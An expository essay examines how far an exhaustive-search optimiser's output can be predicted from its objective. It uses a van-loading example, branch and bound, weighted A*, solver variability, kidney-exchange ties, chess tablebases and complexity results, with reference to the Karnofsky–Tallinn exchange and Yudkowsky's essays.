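# How far the output of an exhaustive-search optimiser can be predicted from its objective

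## The planner that scores every candidate

An exhaustive-search optimiser is a program that predicts the result of every output it could give, scores each predicted result using a fixed rule supplied by the user, and returns the output with the highest score. Programs of this kind solve small packing, routing and scheduling problems. Writers on artificial intelligence have used the same design, with far more options and far better predictions, as a simple model of a very capable planner.

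Anyone can read such a planner's scoring rule, the rule stays the same throughout, and the program skips no candidates. How much a person can predict about the output from the rule still depends on parts of the planner that the rule leaves open, so the whole mechanism has to be explained first.

### The loop

The planner starts with its candidate set, the list of all the outputs it can consider. It passes the first candidate to its world model, the part of the planner that predicts what follows from each candidate. The objective, a fixed scoring rule, turns the predicted result into a number. If that number is higher than the best so far, the planner stores the candidate as the new leader. Otherwise it drops the candidate. It repeats these steps for every remaining candidate, then outputs the leader.

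The email exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contains exactly this kind of loop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it in a few lines of pseudocode to show Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to found Skype, what sort of machine he had in mind. The loop builds the objective from the user's request, then runs through all possible actions. The list of actions and the data behind the predictions stay fixed during the run. Karnofsky compared the machine with Google Maps, which gives the driver a route but does not drive the car. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, which Tallinn doubted, but the loop is worth studying whoever was right. Karnofsky later shortened it to two steps, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces: calculate which action would maximise some parameter given the existing data,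 then summarise that action for the user.

In symbols, the planner returns

a* ∈ argmax { U(M(a)) : a ∈ A }

Here A is the set of candidates and a is any one of them. M is the world model, so M(a) is the result the planner predicts for a. U is the objective (U for "utility"), and U(M(a)) is the score. If the future is uncertain, M(a) can be a range of results with a probability for each, and U can give their average score; the formula stays the same. The output is a*, read "a-star".

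In the formula, "argmax" means the set of candidates with the highest score, whereas "max" would mean the highest score itself. The sign ∈ means "is a member of". An equals sign would be wrong because the set may contain several candidates or, for some infinite candidate sets, none. Any member of it is an optimum, a candidate that no other candidate outscores. The formula therefore restricts the output to the optima, but if there are several, it doesn't specify which one.

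### A van with two best loads

A van can carry 10 units of weight. There are four items: A weighs 5 and is worth 10, B weighs 4 and is worth 40, C weighs 6 and is worth 40, and D weighs 3 and is worth 50. (Item A is unrelated to the set A in the formula.) The candidates are the loads the van can carry. In the world model, everything on board arrives intact, and the objective is the total value delivered.

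Four items allow sixteen combinations, counting the empty van. Six are too heavy (A with C, every load of three items, and all four together), which leaves ten.

| Load | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 5 | 10 |
| {B} | 4 | 40 |
| {C} | 6 | 40 |
| {D} | 3 | 50 |
| {A, B} | 9 | 50 |
| {A, D} | 8 | 60 |
| {B, C} | 10 | 80 |
| {B, D} | 7 | 90 |
| {C, D} | 9 | 90 |

Two loads, {B, D} and {C, D}, tie for the best score of 90. B and C are worth the same, and the difference in their weights doesn't affect the score as long as the load fits. A person who knows the objective, the items and the capacity can therefore narrow the output to these two loads, but can't tell from the objective which one the planner will return.

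The planner still returns a single load because the comparison sign in Karnofsky's loop settles the tie. A new candidate replaces the leader only if its score is strictly greater, so among equals the first one on the list survives. With the loads in the order of the table, {B, D} takes the lead at 90, {C, D} fails to exceed it, and the planner reports {B, D}. With the list reversed, it reports {C, D}. If the programmer writes "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", both answers flip. Karnofsky gave no sign of intending this as a tie rule, but it works as one. Working software often settles ties in ways that are at least as hard to see.

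### What fixes the output

Four things determine what a planner of this kind returns: the candidate set, the objective, the world model and the tie rule, which here includes the order of the list. The van example is small enough to show the effect of each.

If the van can carry only 8 units, {C, D}, which weighs 9, is no longer a candidate, and the planner returns {B, D} under any tie rule. If the van has its original capacity but the world model predicts that B will spoil on the way and arrive worth 10, the score of {B, D} falls to 60 and {C, D} is the only optimum. With the original capacity and prediction, but an objective that subtracts one point per unit of weight, {B, D} scores 83 and {C, D} scores 81, so the planner returns {B, D}. As already shown, changing the tie rule alone can also change which of the two the planner returns.

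In all but the third of these cases, a forecaster who said "the planner will maximise the value delivered" would have been right about the objective, but the load still changed.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, came to a similar view of agents in general in *The Knowledge Level* (1981). He considered an observer who knows an agent's goals, knowledge and available actions, but not its internal workings. The observer predicts from a single principle, that the agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. When two actions both lead to the goal, a supplementary principle, "equipotence of acceptable actions", allows either, and the observer can predict only that the agent will take one of them. Newell called this level of description radically incomplete. By contrast, a complete description of the program and its starting conditions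 is enough to predict all of its behaviour.

Newell's own illustration was a harder case than a tie. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will then marry. Newell's point was that a full account of what the princess knows would still not reveal which door she chose, because her goals conflict and there may be nothing that ranks them. A numerical objective removes that difficulty because it gives every result a number, and so ranks any two results whose numbers differ. Newell thought that an account of behaviour which simply assumed such complete preferences had given up on explaining action by goals and knowledge. That is a fair objection to a theory of how people act, but it has little force for a planner whose programmer wrote the numbers down. An observer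 who knows the planner's candidate set, world model and objective can predict its choice except when candidates tie.

### Ignorance and chance

A planner with all four parts in place is deterministic: the same parts produce the same output on every run. (A tie rule could choose at random, but only among the optima.) A forecaster who fails to predict a deterministic planner either doesn't know one of the four parts or knows them all but cannot do the calculation.

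The second kind of failure sets in quickly as items are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Forty items allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, which a computer checking a billion a second can get through in about eighteen minutes. A person with a pencil could not check them all, even with all the information the computer has.

To a forecaster, ignorance of this sort can look just like chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) separates the two with a thought experiment about chess. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for any position, the probability he would give to each move that the former world champion Garry Kasparov might make. A computer then plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same whether he faces the computer or Kasparov, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose badly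 to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer plays it, but if Kasparov plays it, Yudkowsky has probably missed something. He attributes the difference to his not being "logically omniscient", meaning that he doesn't work out everything that follows from what he already knows.

The exhaustive planner is like Kasparov in this comparison, but in one respect it is easier to forecast. Yudkowsky notes that predicting Kasparov's exact moves would require predicting his errors too. The planner may predict badly or score the wrong thing, but it scores every candidate on its list, so a forecaster doesn't have to model oversights.

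Yudkowsky explains the source of the surprise more clearly in a companion essay, *Lawful Creativity* (2008). He argues that an idea strikes people as creative when it ranks high in their order of preference but low in the order in which they search. His example is an engineer from the age of horses, who would have thought it very unlikely that a good vehicle had a fire inside it. The engine was a good solution by the engineer's own standards, but one the engineer would have considered late or never.

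The same thing can happen with the van. A sensible person might load the items in order of value per unit of weight, starting with D and then B, after which neither C nor A fits. That load, {B, D}, is worth 90, and the person may well stop there. If the planner's list runs in reverse, the planner returns {C, D}, which the person never considered. The person knew the objective exactly and shared it, but did not have the rest of the list or know the order in which the planner would read it.

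### Three things to predict

"Predicting the planner" can mean three different things, and knowledge of the objective helps with them unequally.

One may try to predict the score, U(M(a*)). Every optimum has the same score, so the tie rule does not affect it. For the van, the score is 90. The planner computes this figure from its own predictions, so the van's actual earnings may differ.

A forecaster can also try to predict a property of the output, meaning any statement about it that is either true or false. "The load includes D" and "the load leaves A behind" are both properties. Both hold for the tied loads {B, D} and {C, D}, so a forecaster can be sure of them without knowing how the planner breaks ties. "The load weighs less than 8" holds for only one of the two. "The load weighs no more than 10" is also certain, but it is true of every candidate, so a forecaster could predict it without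 knowing the objective.

The exact output, meaning the candidate that the planner returns, is the hardest target to predict. Someone who knows that candidate, the world model and the objective can calculate its score and check any of its properties. The score alone does not identify the candidate, because two loads are consistent with a score of 90.

Everyday predictions of other people's behaviour tend to aim at the first two targets. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict the friend's turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He says this confidence depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough to get him there, and knowing the city. In the planner's terms, these are the objective, the quality of the search and the accuracy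 of the world model, so the prediction relies on more than knowledge of the objective.

Claims that capable planners are unpredictable often concern the third target, the exact output. Roman Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers what he presents as a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives. Even if the proof holds, someone could still forecast the system's score well and know a great deal about the properties of what it does.

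So we have to ask separately how well a forecaster who knows U, but may know much less about A, M and the tie rule, can predict the score, each property of interest and the exact output.

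## How the search is carried out and what that adds to the output

Karnofsky's loop uses full enumeration, so it scores every candidate. This is practical only for small problems. A computer that takes about eighteen minutes to search forty items would need about thirty-six years for sixty. Programs that solve larger problems must skip most candidates. Some can still guarantee an optimum, while others return a good candidate without that guarantee. Without the guarantee, the output depends on the search method as well as the objective, so a forecaster needs to know which kind of program is running.

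### Branch and bound

In 1960 Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced the method now called branch and bound. It is an exact search, so it always returns an optimum, but it can reject whole groups of candidates without scoring each one.

The search needs a bound for each group of candidates, a number that no score in the group can exceed. The bound is optimistic, meaning it may be higher than the group's best score. The search repeats four steps.

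1. Branch: split a group of candidates into smaller groups, such as the loads that include item B and the loads that don't.
2. Bound: calculate the optimistic bound for each new group.
3. Update: if the calculation turns up a real candidate that scores more than the leader, make it the new leader.
4. Discard: drop every group whose bound is no higher than the leader's score.

When no groups remain, the search returns the leader.

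A short proof shows that discarding never loses the best score. Suppose the search drops a group G, with bound b(G), when the leader's score is L. Every candidate a in G then satisfies

U(M(a)) ≤ b(G) ≤ L.

The leader's score can only rise after G is discarded, so nothing in G can outscore the final leader. If the candidate set is finite, repeated splitting eventually produces groups of one, whose bound is the candidate's own score. Every candidate therefore ends up in a discarded group, and none outscores the leader that the search returns.

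Both inequalities in the proof allow equality, so a discarded group may contain a candidate that ties with the final leader. The method is therefore guaranteed to find the best score, but not every candidate that achieves it.

### The van again

For the van, a convenient upper bound is the value of the best load if items could be cut up. Half of C, for example, would weigh 3 and be worth 20. Loads of whole items would still be allowed, so the bound is at least as high as the value of the best real load.

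The best fractional load is also easy to find. The search puts in the items the group requires, then adds the other available items in descending order of value per unit of weight (D, B, C, A) and cuts the last one to fit. For the full set of loads, this gives D, B and half of C, worth 110.

Suppose the search splits on B, then A, then C, and always works next on the open group with the highest bound.

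| Group | Best fractional load | Bound | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| all loads | D, B, half of C | 110 | split on B |
| with B | D, B, half of C | 110 | split on A |
| without B | D, C, a fifth of A | 92 | wait, then split on A |
| with A and B | A, B, a third of D | 66.7 | discard |
| with B, without A | D, B, half of C | 110 | split on C |
| with B and C, without A | B, C | 80 | first leader |
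| with B, without A or C | D, B | 90 | new leader |
| with A, without B | A, D, a third of C | 73.3 | discard |
| without A or B | D, C | 90 | discard |

The search finds {B, D} at 90. The loads without B have a bound of 92, so one of them might still be better, and the search splits them by whether they include A. Those with A can reach no more than 73.3. Those without A have a bound of exactly 90, and the load that produces this bound, {C, D}, contains only whole items. The search has therefore calculated the other optimum, but discards it because its value does not exceed the 90 already found.

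Computing nine bounds saves very little work when the van has only ten possible loads. On larger problems, one early discard can remove a quarter or half of all candidates, but a saving that large is not guaranteed. The bounds of 66.7 and 73.3 also prove that no optimum includes A.

If the search instead splits on C first, then A, then B, the loads with C have a bound of 100 and those without it have a bound of 96. The search explores the loads with C first. A and C together are too heavy, so it leaves A out and splits on B, which gives {B, C} at 80 and {C, D} at 90. When it goes back to the loads without C, those with A have a bound of 80 and those without A have a bound of exactly 90, from {B, D}. This does not improve on {C, D}, so this time the search discards {B, D} and returns {C, D}.

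The order in which the search visits the groups can have the same effect. A common rule is to split on the item that the fractional load has cut, so on the van the search starts with C. With that rule, a search that always visits the group with the highest bound next returns {B, D}. A search that tries including each item before leaving it out, and finishes one branch before starting the next, returns {C, D}.

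The order of the list and the comparison sign determined which of the tied loads Karnofsky's loop returned. In branch and bound, that depends on the splitting order, the visiting order and the discard test. To see both loads, a programmer can have the search discard a group only when its bound is strictly below the best score found so far, and store any ties it finds. The search then has more groups to work through, and a large problem may produce a great many ties to store.

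### Searches that settle for less

Route-finding programs often use a related method called A* ("A-star"). Here the objective is to minimise a cost, such as travel time. For each partial route the program calculates

f = g + h,

where g is the time taken so far and h is an estimate of the time remaining. As long as h is never too high, f is an optimistic bound for every way of completing that route. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest f, and it stops when a complete route has the lowest f of all. Every unfinished route then has a bound at least as high, so none of them can turn out quicker.

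A driver can reach a destination through P or Q. The route through P takes 10 minutes, with 2 to reach P and 8 from there. The route through Q takes 11 minutes, with 6 to reach Q and 5 from there. The program estimates the remaining time correctly from P, as 8 minutes, but too low from Q, as 3 minutes. A* therefore gives P a total of 10 and Q a total of 9, so it extends the route through Q first and finds that it takes 11 minutes. It then extends the route through P, which now has the lower total, and returns that 10-minute route.

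Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number w greater than 1, so that f = g + wh. This usually makes the search faster because it favours partial routes that seem close to the destination. With w set to 1.5, P gets 2 + 12 = 14 and Q gets 6 + 4.5 = 10.5. The program extends the route through Q, finds that it takes 11 minutes, and returns it because 11 is below 14, even though the route through P is faster.

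The search still guarantees a route that takes at most w times as long as the fastest one, which here means at most 15 minutes. Until the search reaches the destination by the fastest route, some part of that route is still waiting to be extended, and multiplying h by 1.5 can't raise its total above 15, so a complete route of more than 15 minutes would never come first. With w set to 1.1, P's total is 10.8, and the program goes back and finds the 10-minute route. The output can therefore change with w even when the roads and the objective stay the same. A forecaster who knows the roads, the objective and w can rule out routes that take more than w times the fastest time, but also needs the estimates to predict which of the remaining routes the program will return.

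In 2012 Yudkowsky argued against Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps, pointing out that a route planner doesn't check all possible routes. He said that if he were designing one he would begin with A*, and if that was too slow he would try something like weighted A*. The program would then suggest an approximation to the best route, and the exact steps would depend on the algorithm, even if the program had the precise cost of every route it looked at.

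Yudkowsky gave Rubik's Cube as a harder case. The objective is clear, since anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution. By his account, it still took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Even that program did not always give the shortest solution. He expected that a planner able to tackle problems of every kind would likewise return a good answer at best, and that the answer would reflect both the objective and what its algorithm could easily invent in the computing time available.

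Weighted A* supports his claim that the output depends on the search algorithm, and the same is true of any search that may stop short of an optimum. He also expects that a very capable planner would have to stop short, because he judges that its problems would be too hard to solve exactly. That is less certain, since branch and bound can sometimes prove an answer optimal without examining most of the alternatives. When a planner carries out an exact search, the algorithm can affect the output only by choosing among tied optima.

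### When working solvers stop

The main software that uses branch and bound solves mixed-integer programs, in which the objective and constraints are linear (sums of quantities times fixed numbers) and some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Loading the van is one such problem, with a quantity of 0 or 1 for each item. Lodi and Tramontani (2013) explain in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* that solvers drop the whole-number requirement, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the result to guide the search. Cutting up item C was an example of this step, which specialists call the linear relaxation.

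A branch-and-bound solver is exact if it runs to the end, but users often let it stop sooner. At any moment, no remaining candidate can score above the highest bound among the groups not yet fully searched or ruled out. The gap is the difference between that bound and the best score found so far, divided by the best score. A user can tell the solver to stop when the gap is small enough.

In the van example, the search that splits on the cut item and takes the group with the highest bound first finds {B, C} as its first leader, with a value of 80, while another group still has a bound of 96. The gap is 20 per cent, so a user who had chosen a tolerance of 25 per cent would get {B, C}, which is not an optimum.

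Practical tolerances are much tighter. The blog post *performance of similar mip models* (2010) compares running times for a model with 3,000 yes-or-no variables, where each run stops when the gap is 0.05 per cent. Many of the objective values are around 19, so a run may miss the best value by about 0.01. Any candidate within that distance of the best is a possible output, so a forecaster has to consider near-ties as well as ties.

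Many runs reach their time limit before the solver can prove that a solution is optimal. In *To Race or Not to Race?*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026) examined 101,615 runs of SCIP, a non-commercial solver, with a limit of four hours each. SCIP proved an optimum in 42,877 runs and reached the time limit in 56,452. The problems came from MIPLIB 2017, a library for testing solvers that includes some very hard cases, so everyday users should expect a better success rate. When a run reaches the limit, the user gets the best solution found so far, if there is one, and a bound on how much better the optimum could be.

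### The same problem in a different order

A solver can take very different amounts of time on mathematically the same problem. Emilie Danna gave an example in a 2008 talk. Version 11 of the commercial solver CPLEX solved a sports-scheduling problem called 10teams in 0.41 seconds on a Linux computer, without branching. On a computer running AIX, another operating system, the same version took 41.39 seconds and worked through 1,426 groups of candidate solutions.

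Researchers call this performance variability, and Lodi and Tramontani trace much of it to ties inside the search. A solver scores each possible split and takes the one with the highest score. If several tie for the highest, it commonly takes the first, so listing the variables in another order can lead to a different split and a different search. Computers also round in slightly different ways, which can create a tie on one machine and break it on another. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) notes that even a solver that is deterministic in principle can behave differently when its input is reordered.

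The relaxation can also have ties, because several fractional solutions, or several internal descriptions of the same solution, may be equally good. The solver continues from whichever one its arithmetic reaches. Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026), in *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering*, point out that these alternatives give the same bound but can offer different quantities to split on. Someone who knew every bound at the start of the search might therefore still be unable to predict where it would go next.

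Changing the order of a problem's variables and constraints can greatly change how long a solver takes. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010), in *MIPLIB 2010*, had the solver SCIP solve each of 67 problems 100 times with the variables and constraints in random order. None of the problems behaved identically in all 100 runs. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest for the steadiest problem, and 915 times as long for the least steady.

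More recent solvers still have this problem. In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems, changing the order of the variables and constraints and the seed, the number that starts the solver's random-number generator. Many problems were stable, but on one, most runs finished in well under a minute while eleven were still going after four hours. Nobody had previously found a solution to another of the problems and proved it optimal. Two of the 100 runs did, one in about two minutes and the other in almost three hours. Variability tended to be higher when the same numbers recurred in the objective, as 40 does for items B and C. The researchers think this is because repeated numbers create more ties.

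All of these measurements concern the course of the search, mainly its running time, and not how often finished runs return different answers. Two runs that both finish with a proof of optimality must agree on the best score, apart from tolerances and rounding, and if there is only one optimum, they must also agree on the answer. Running time does affect the answer when there is a time limit, because slow runs stop with the best solution they have found so far.

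Racing several copies of a solver against each other can also affect the answer. In *To Race or Not to Race?*, Adegbindin and colleagues used their records to work out what would happen if four runs with different seeds started together and the first proof ended the race. The share of attempts that ended in a proof rose only from 43.0 to 45.7 per cent, but on the 113 problems where some seeds had succeeded and others had failed, it rose from 47.5 to 70.7 per cent. Racing therefore clearly helps on some problems, but if several optima tie, which one the user receives could depend on which processor happened to be faster.

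### When the tied answers differ

Kidney exchange shows why the choice among optima can matter. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney they can't accept, and exchange programmes arrange for such pairs to swap donors. Suppose pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or pair 3, but pairs 2 and 3 can't swap with each other. Either swap gives two transplants. If the objective is the number of transplants, the two plans tie, and the tie rule determines whether the patient in pair 2 or the patient in pair 3 gets no transplant.

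Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, write that the organisations' integer programs yield only one solution, which leaves the choice of pairs "up to the whims of solvers". They propose choosing the plan by a lottery that gives the pairs fairer chances. In their simulations over time, optimising for fairness could shorten waits, and simply shuffling the pairs before each calculation did nearly as well. Shuffling leaves the patients, the possible swaps and the objective unchanged, so it can help only by changing which solution the solver returns. This is indirect evidence that the search affects the answers, but it is better evidence than any measurement of running time. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) found very few papers on how to select fairly and openly among the optimal solutions of a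 general integer program.

In other problems the optimum is flat, meaning a continuous range of answers shares the best score. Cotton (2026), in *Scalable Inversion of Contests with Correlated Performances, Including Softmax and Multinomial Probit*, found a clear example in software for analysing races. The software's main task is to infer contestants' abilities from their chances of winning. Cotton proves that, once the pattern of random variation is fixed, this task has a single answer, apart from an equal shift in everyone's ability.

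The flat optimum appeared in a separate step, in which the program uses three shared factors to approximate how the contestants' performances vary together, and searches for the approximation with the smallest error. Cotton ran this step from several starting points on contestants in six groups, with equal correlations inside each group. Every run reached the same error, to every digit, but the fitted approximations implied different winning probabilities. Turning one set of probabilities into another would mean moving a quarter of the total from some contestants to others.

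The six groups differed in five equally important ways, and three factors could capture only some of that variation. Any choice of three did equally well on the objective. When Cotton raised the number of factors to five, the disagreement almost disappeared.

Ties caused no such trouble when every pair of contestants had the same correlation. Many descriptions were again optimal, but they all gave the same chances of winning, so a forecaster who wanted only those chances would not need to know which one the program chose. Cotton advises users to compare the races that different starting points produce, because comparing only the errors would not show whether the races differ.

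## Predicting the score, a property or the exact output

Chess endings offer a check on all three kinds of prediction, because computers have worked out the result of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Endgame tablebases store these results. They list whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw if both sides play perfectly, and often how many moves a win will take.

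A chess program with a tablebase is a small exhaustive planner whose candidates are the legal moves. It looks up the position that each move leads to and plays the move with the best entry. The table serves as the world model, with entries calculated for an opponent who resists for as long as possible. The objective is to win quickly, or failing that to draw, or failing that to lose slowly. The table is calculated entirely from the rules of chess, so a person who knows the rules but can't predict the program's move is missing only the calculation.

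### Working backwards from mate

The simplest useful table covers a white king and queen against a lone black king. The three pieces can be placed in about 37,000 ways, counting mirror images as one. The program works backwards from the end of the game.

1. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Mark every position in which White is to move and can reach a marked position.
3. Mark every position in which Black is to move, has at least one legal move, and can reach only marked positions.
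4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they produce no new marks.

Suppose White can move the king to c6, after which Black's king can go only to b8 or d8. The queen then mates on b7 or d7. Step 2 marks the positions where the queen is about to mate, step 3 marks the one where Black must move to b8 or d8, and the next round marks the position before White's king moved. Because the program marks each position in the earliest round it can, the number of rounds gives the shortest distance to mate that White can force. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw.

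With more pieces, a capture or promotion leads into another table, so the program has to build the smaller tables first. In 2018, Bojun Guo completed a compact set of the seven-piece tables, which cover about 424 trillion positions. According to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by the chess site Lichess, one of his two machines had 384 processing threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

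Eight pieces allow nearly a hundred times as many positions as seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece table by the physicist Marc Bourzutschky, which Niklas Fiekas helped him put online in 2025. It covers only positions where a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. These make up 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. Lichess says the full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

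The longest forced win grew rapidly as endgame tables covered more pieces. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the records as 115 moves for five pieces, 262 for six and 549 for seven. People expected eight pieces to bring a win of more than 1,000 moves, but the longest that Bourzutschky had found was 584. The 549 counts moves to checkmate, while the 584 counts moves to checkmate or to a won ending with fewer pieces. The seven-piece record counted the second way is 517, so the eighth piece has so far added 67 moves. Nobody has computed every eight-piece position, so a longer win may exist, but people who knew the objective exactly still forecast the score poorly by extending a trend.

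Even the basic result, a win, draw or loss, can surprise experts. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a lone knight could hold a draw against two bishops by setting up a fortress, a defensive position that the attacker can't break. The tables show that the bishops generally win, although the win can take 78 moves.

The moves are even harder to predict. After playing through some of the longest six-piece wins, the chess writer Tim Krabbé concluded that a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner. Lichess also gives examples from shorter endings. Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 from a position that the table lists as a win for White, as did Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson in 2023.

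### Two ways to win perfectly

The instruction "play perfectly" isn't enough to identify a chess move, because programmers measure the distance to victory in different ways. Some endgame tables minimise the number of moves to checkmate. Others keep the position won while minimising the number of moves to the next capture, promotion or checkmate. A third kind does the same but counts any pawn move, not only a promotion.

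In one standard illustration, White's queen can take a rook or give check. Both moves force mate, the capture on the third move and the check on the second. A table that counts moves to mate therefore ranks the check first. A table that counts moves to the next capture ranks taking the rook first, since that reaches its target in one move and the check takes two.

Someone who knows only that the program plays to win can predict the result but not the move. In this example, knowing which distance the program minimises is enough to predict the move, but other positions have several equally quick moves. The choice of distance can also affect the result. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so many of the record wins would count as draws in a tournament. According to Lichess, the only common distance that reliably avoids such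 draws where possible is the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move, calculated with the fifty-move rule taken into account. The site's seven-piece tables use that distance, but its new eight-piece tables count moves to the next capture or promotion. A program that follows both sets will therefore choose moves by a different criterion once only seven pieces remain.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

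Yudkowsky considers it normal to be able to predict the outcome a capable planner will reach but not the steps it will take. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore show up in the high probability he gives to final positions where Kasparov has won. A vast number of possible games fit that forecast, but a draw or a loss for Kasparov would prove it wrong.

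The forecast also holds when the starting point changes. If the friend who drives Yudkowsky to the airport lived in another part of the city, every turn might be different, but Yudkowsky would still expect to arrive.

One reader objected that this pattern is unremarkable because the same is true of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, we can forecast the room's temperature well but only poorly forecast when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The heating comes on at different times to keep the temperature steady. The reader accepts the pattern and denies only that it is peculiar to intelligence. This helps with the exhaustive planner, because we can forecast its result without first deciding whether it is intelligent.

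Another reader pointed out that a pinball also ends up in a predictable place by an unpredictable path. A third replied that the two predictions require different knowledge. The chance of each bounce is enough to work out where the ball will end up, but predicting the result of Kasparov's game also requires knowing that he is trying to win. The list of chances that Yudkowsky gives to each move is not enough, because the computer that draws its moves at random from the same list loses.

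The airport forecast depends on the friend's wishes, planning and knowledge of the city, and also on whether the airport can be reached in time. Chess forecasts also depend on what is achievable, and even an expert can misjudge that. Kasparov can't win a lost position against perfect defence. An expert who trusted Kling and Horwitz would have expected a perfect player with two bishops to draw against a knight. The expert would have been right about the player's aim and skill but wrong about the best result available, which was a win.

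Past results often supply this missing knowledge. Kasparov has beaten many grandmasters from the usual starting position, and people regularly reach airports by car. A planner with a new objective has no such history, so to predict its score, a forecaster must either find a bound on what is possible or do the planner's calculation.

Predicting each exact move is much harder. A person who always knew where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well by copying it, so a weaker player can't always predict its moves. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the reference site Arbital, calls this limit "Vingean unpredictability". Tablebases are consistent with the limit, because someone with a copy of the table and the tie rule can predict every move of a perfect player and can also play perfectly by looking the moves up.

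Properties of the output are harder to predict than its score but easier than the exact output. In his other essay on Kasparov, Yudkowsky makes some predictions about single moves. He is confident that Kasparov won't allow an immediate checkmate if he can avoid it. He is less sure that Kasparov won't leave his queen open to capture, because giving up the queen is sometimes the best move. For a planner that scores every candidate, there is an exact way to tell safe predictions of this kind from risky ones.

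### A test for properties

Take any property P, such as "the load includes D". Let V be the best score among all candidates, and V(not P) the best score among those that lack P. Then, for a finite candidate set,

if V(not P) < V, every optimum has P.

If V(not P) is less than V, every optimum has P, because an optimum scores V and no candidate without P scores that much. If V(not P) equals V, at least one optimum lacks P, so a forecaster who doesn't know how the optimiser breaks ties can't be sure the output will have P.

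In the van example, the best load without D is {B, C}, worth 80. The overall best is worth 90, so the chosen load must include D. The best load without B is {C, D}, worth 90, and the best load without C is also worth 90, so the forecaster can't tell whether B or C will be included. The test also works on combinations. A load with both B and C is worth at most 80, and a load with neither is worth at most 60, so the forecaster can be sure that the chosen load will contain exactly one of them, but can't tell which.

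The difference between V and V(not P) also shows how inexact the search can be before the prediction may fail. For D the difference is 10. If the user lets the solver stop at any load within 5 points of the best, D is certain to be included. If the user lets it stop within 10, the solver may return {B, C}.

A forecaster can sometimes predict that the output will have P without knowing the exact value of either quantity, by finding one candidate that scores more than an upper bound on everything without P. Allowing items to be cut to fit, as branch and bound does, gives an upper bound of 80 for loads without D. The load {B, D} fits without cutting any items and is worth 90, so the forecaster can be sure that D will be included without knowing whether 90 is the maximum.

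Predicting the exact output is the extreme case, where P is the property of being one particular candidate. The test is then whether that candidate is the only optimum. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, Black's only drawing move at move 66 was bishop to h1. Every other move loses, so any perfect player would choose it, whatever the tie rule. Yet Lichess reports that it took about thirty years to establish convincingly that no other move draws.

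### What the test costs

Finding V(not P) means solving the planner's own problem again with some candidates removed. Removing the loads that include a given item from a forty-item problem still leaves about 550 billion combinations. A program that scores every candidate can record the best load with and without each item, which covers all forty items in one pass, but that pass still has to include every combination. Branch and bound skips candidates, so it may need a new search for each property.

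A common way to check whether an answer is unique is to forbid it and solve again. After the van's solver returns {B, D}, the user adds a rule against that load, and the second run returns {C, D} with the same score. If the second score had been lower, the first answer would have been the only optimum.

Complexity theorists have asked whether a cleverer method could always avoid this work. Their usual example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the candidates are round trips, or tours, that visit each city on a list once, and the best is the shortest. A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Is there a tour of at most 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, since a tour of 950 kilometres would prove that the answer is yes. A question belongs to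 the class coNP if every "no" answer has evidence of this kind. A question is complete for its class if every other question in the class can be quickly translated into it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them.

*Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in OT*, a paper about a theory of grammar, sets out how the questions about tours compare.

| Question about the shortest tour | What makes it hard | Complete for |
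|---|---|---|
| Is it at most k long? | finding a short enough tour | NP |
| Is it at least k long? | ruling out every shorter tour | coNP |
| Is it exactly k long? | doing both | the class Dᵖ |
| Is it the only one of its length? | finding the length and ruling out a second tour | the class Pᴺᴾ |

Checking the planner's answer is also hard, because deciding whether a given tour is the shortest is coNP-complete. Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved this, and *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* (De Biasi, 2014) gives another proof.

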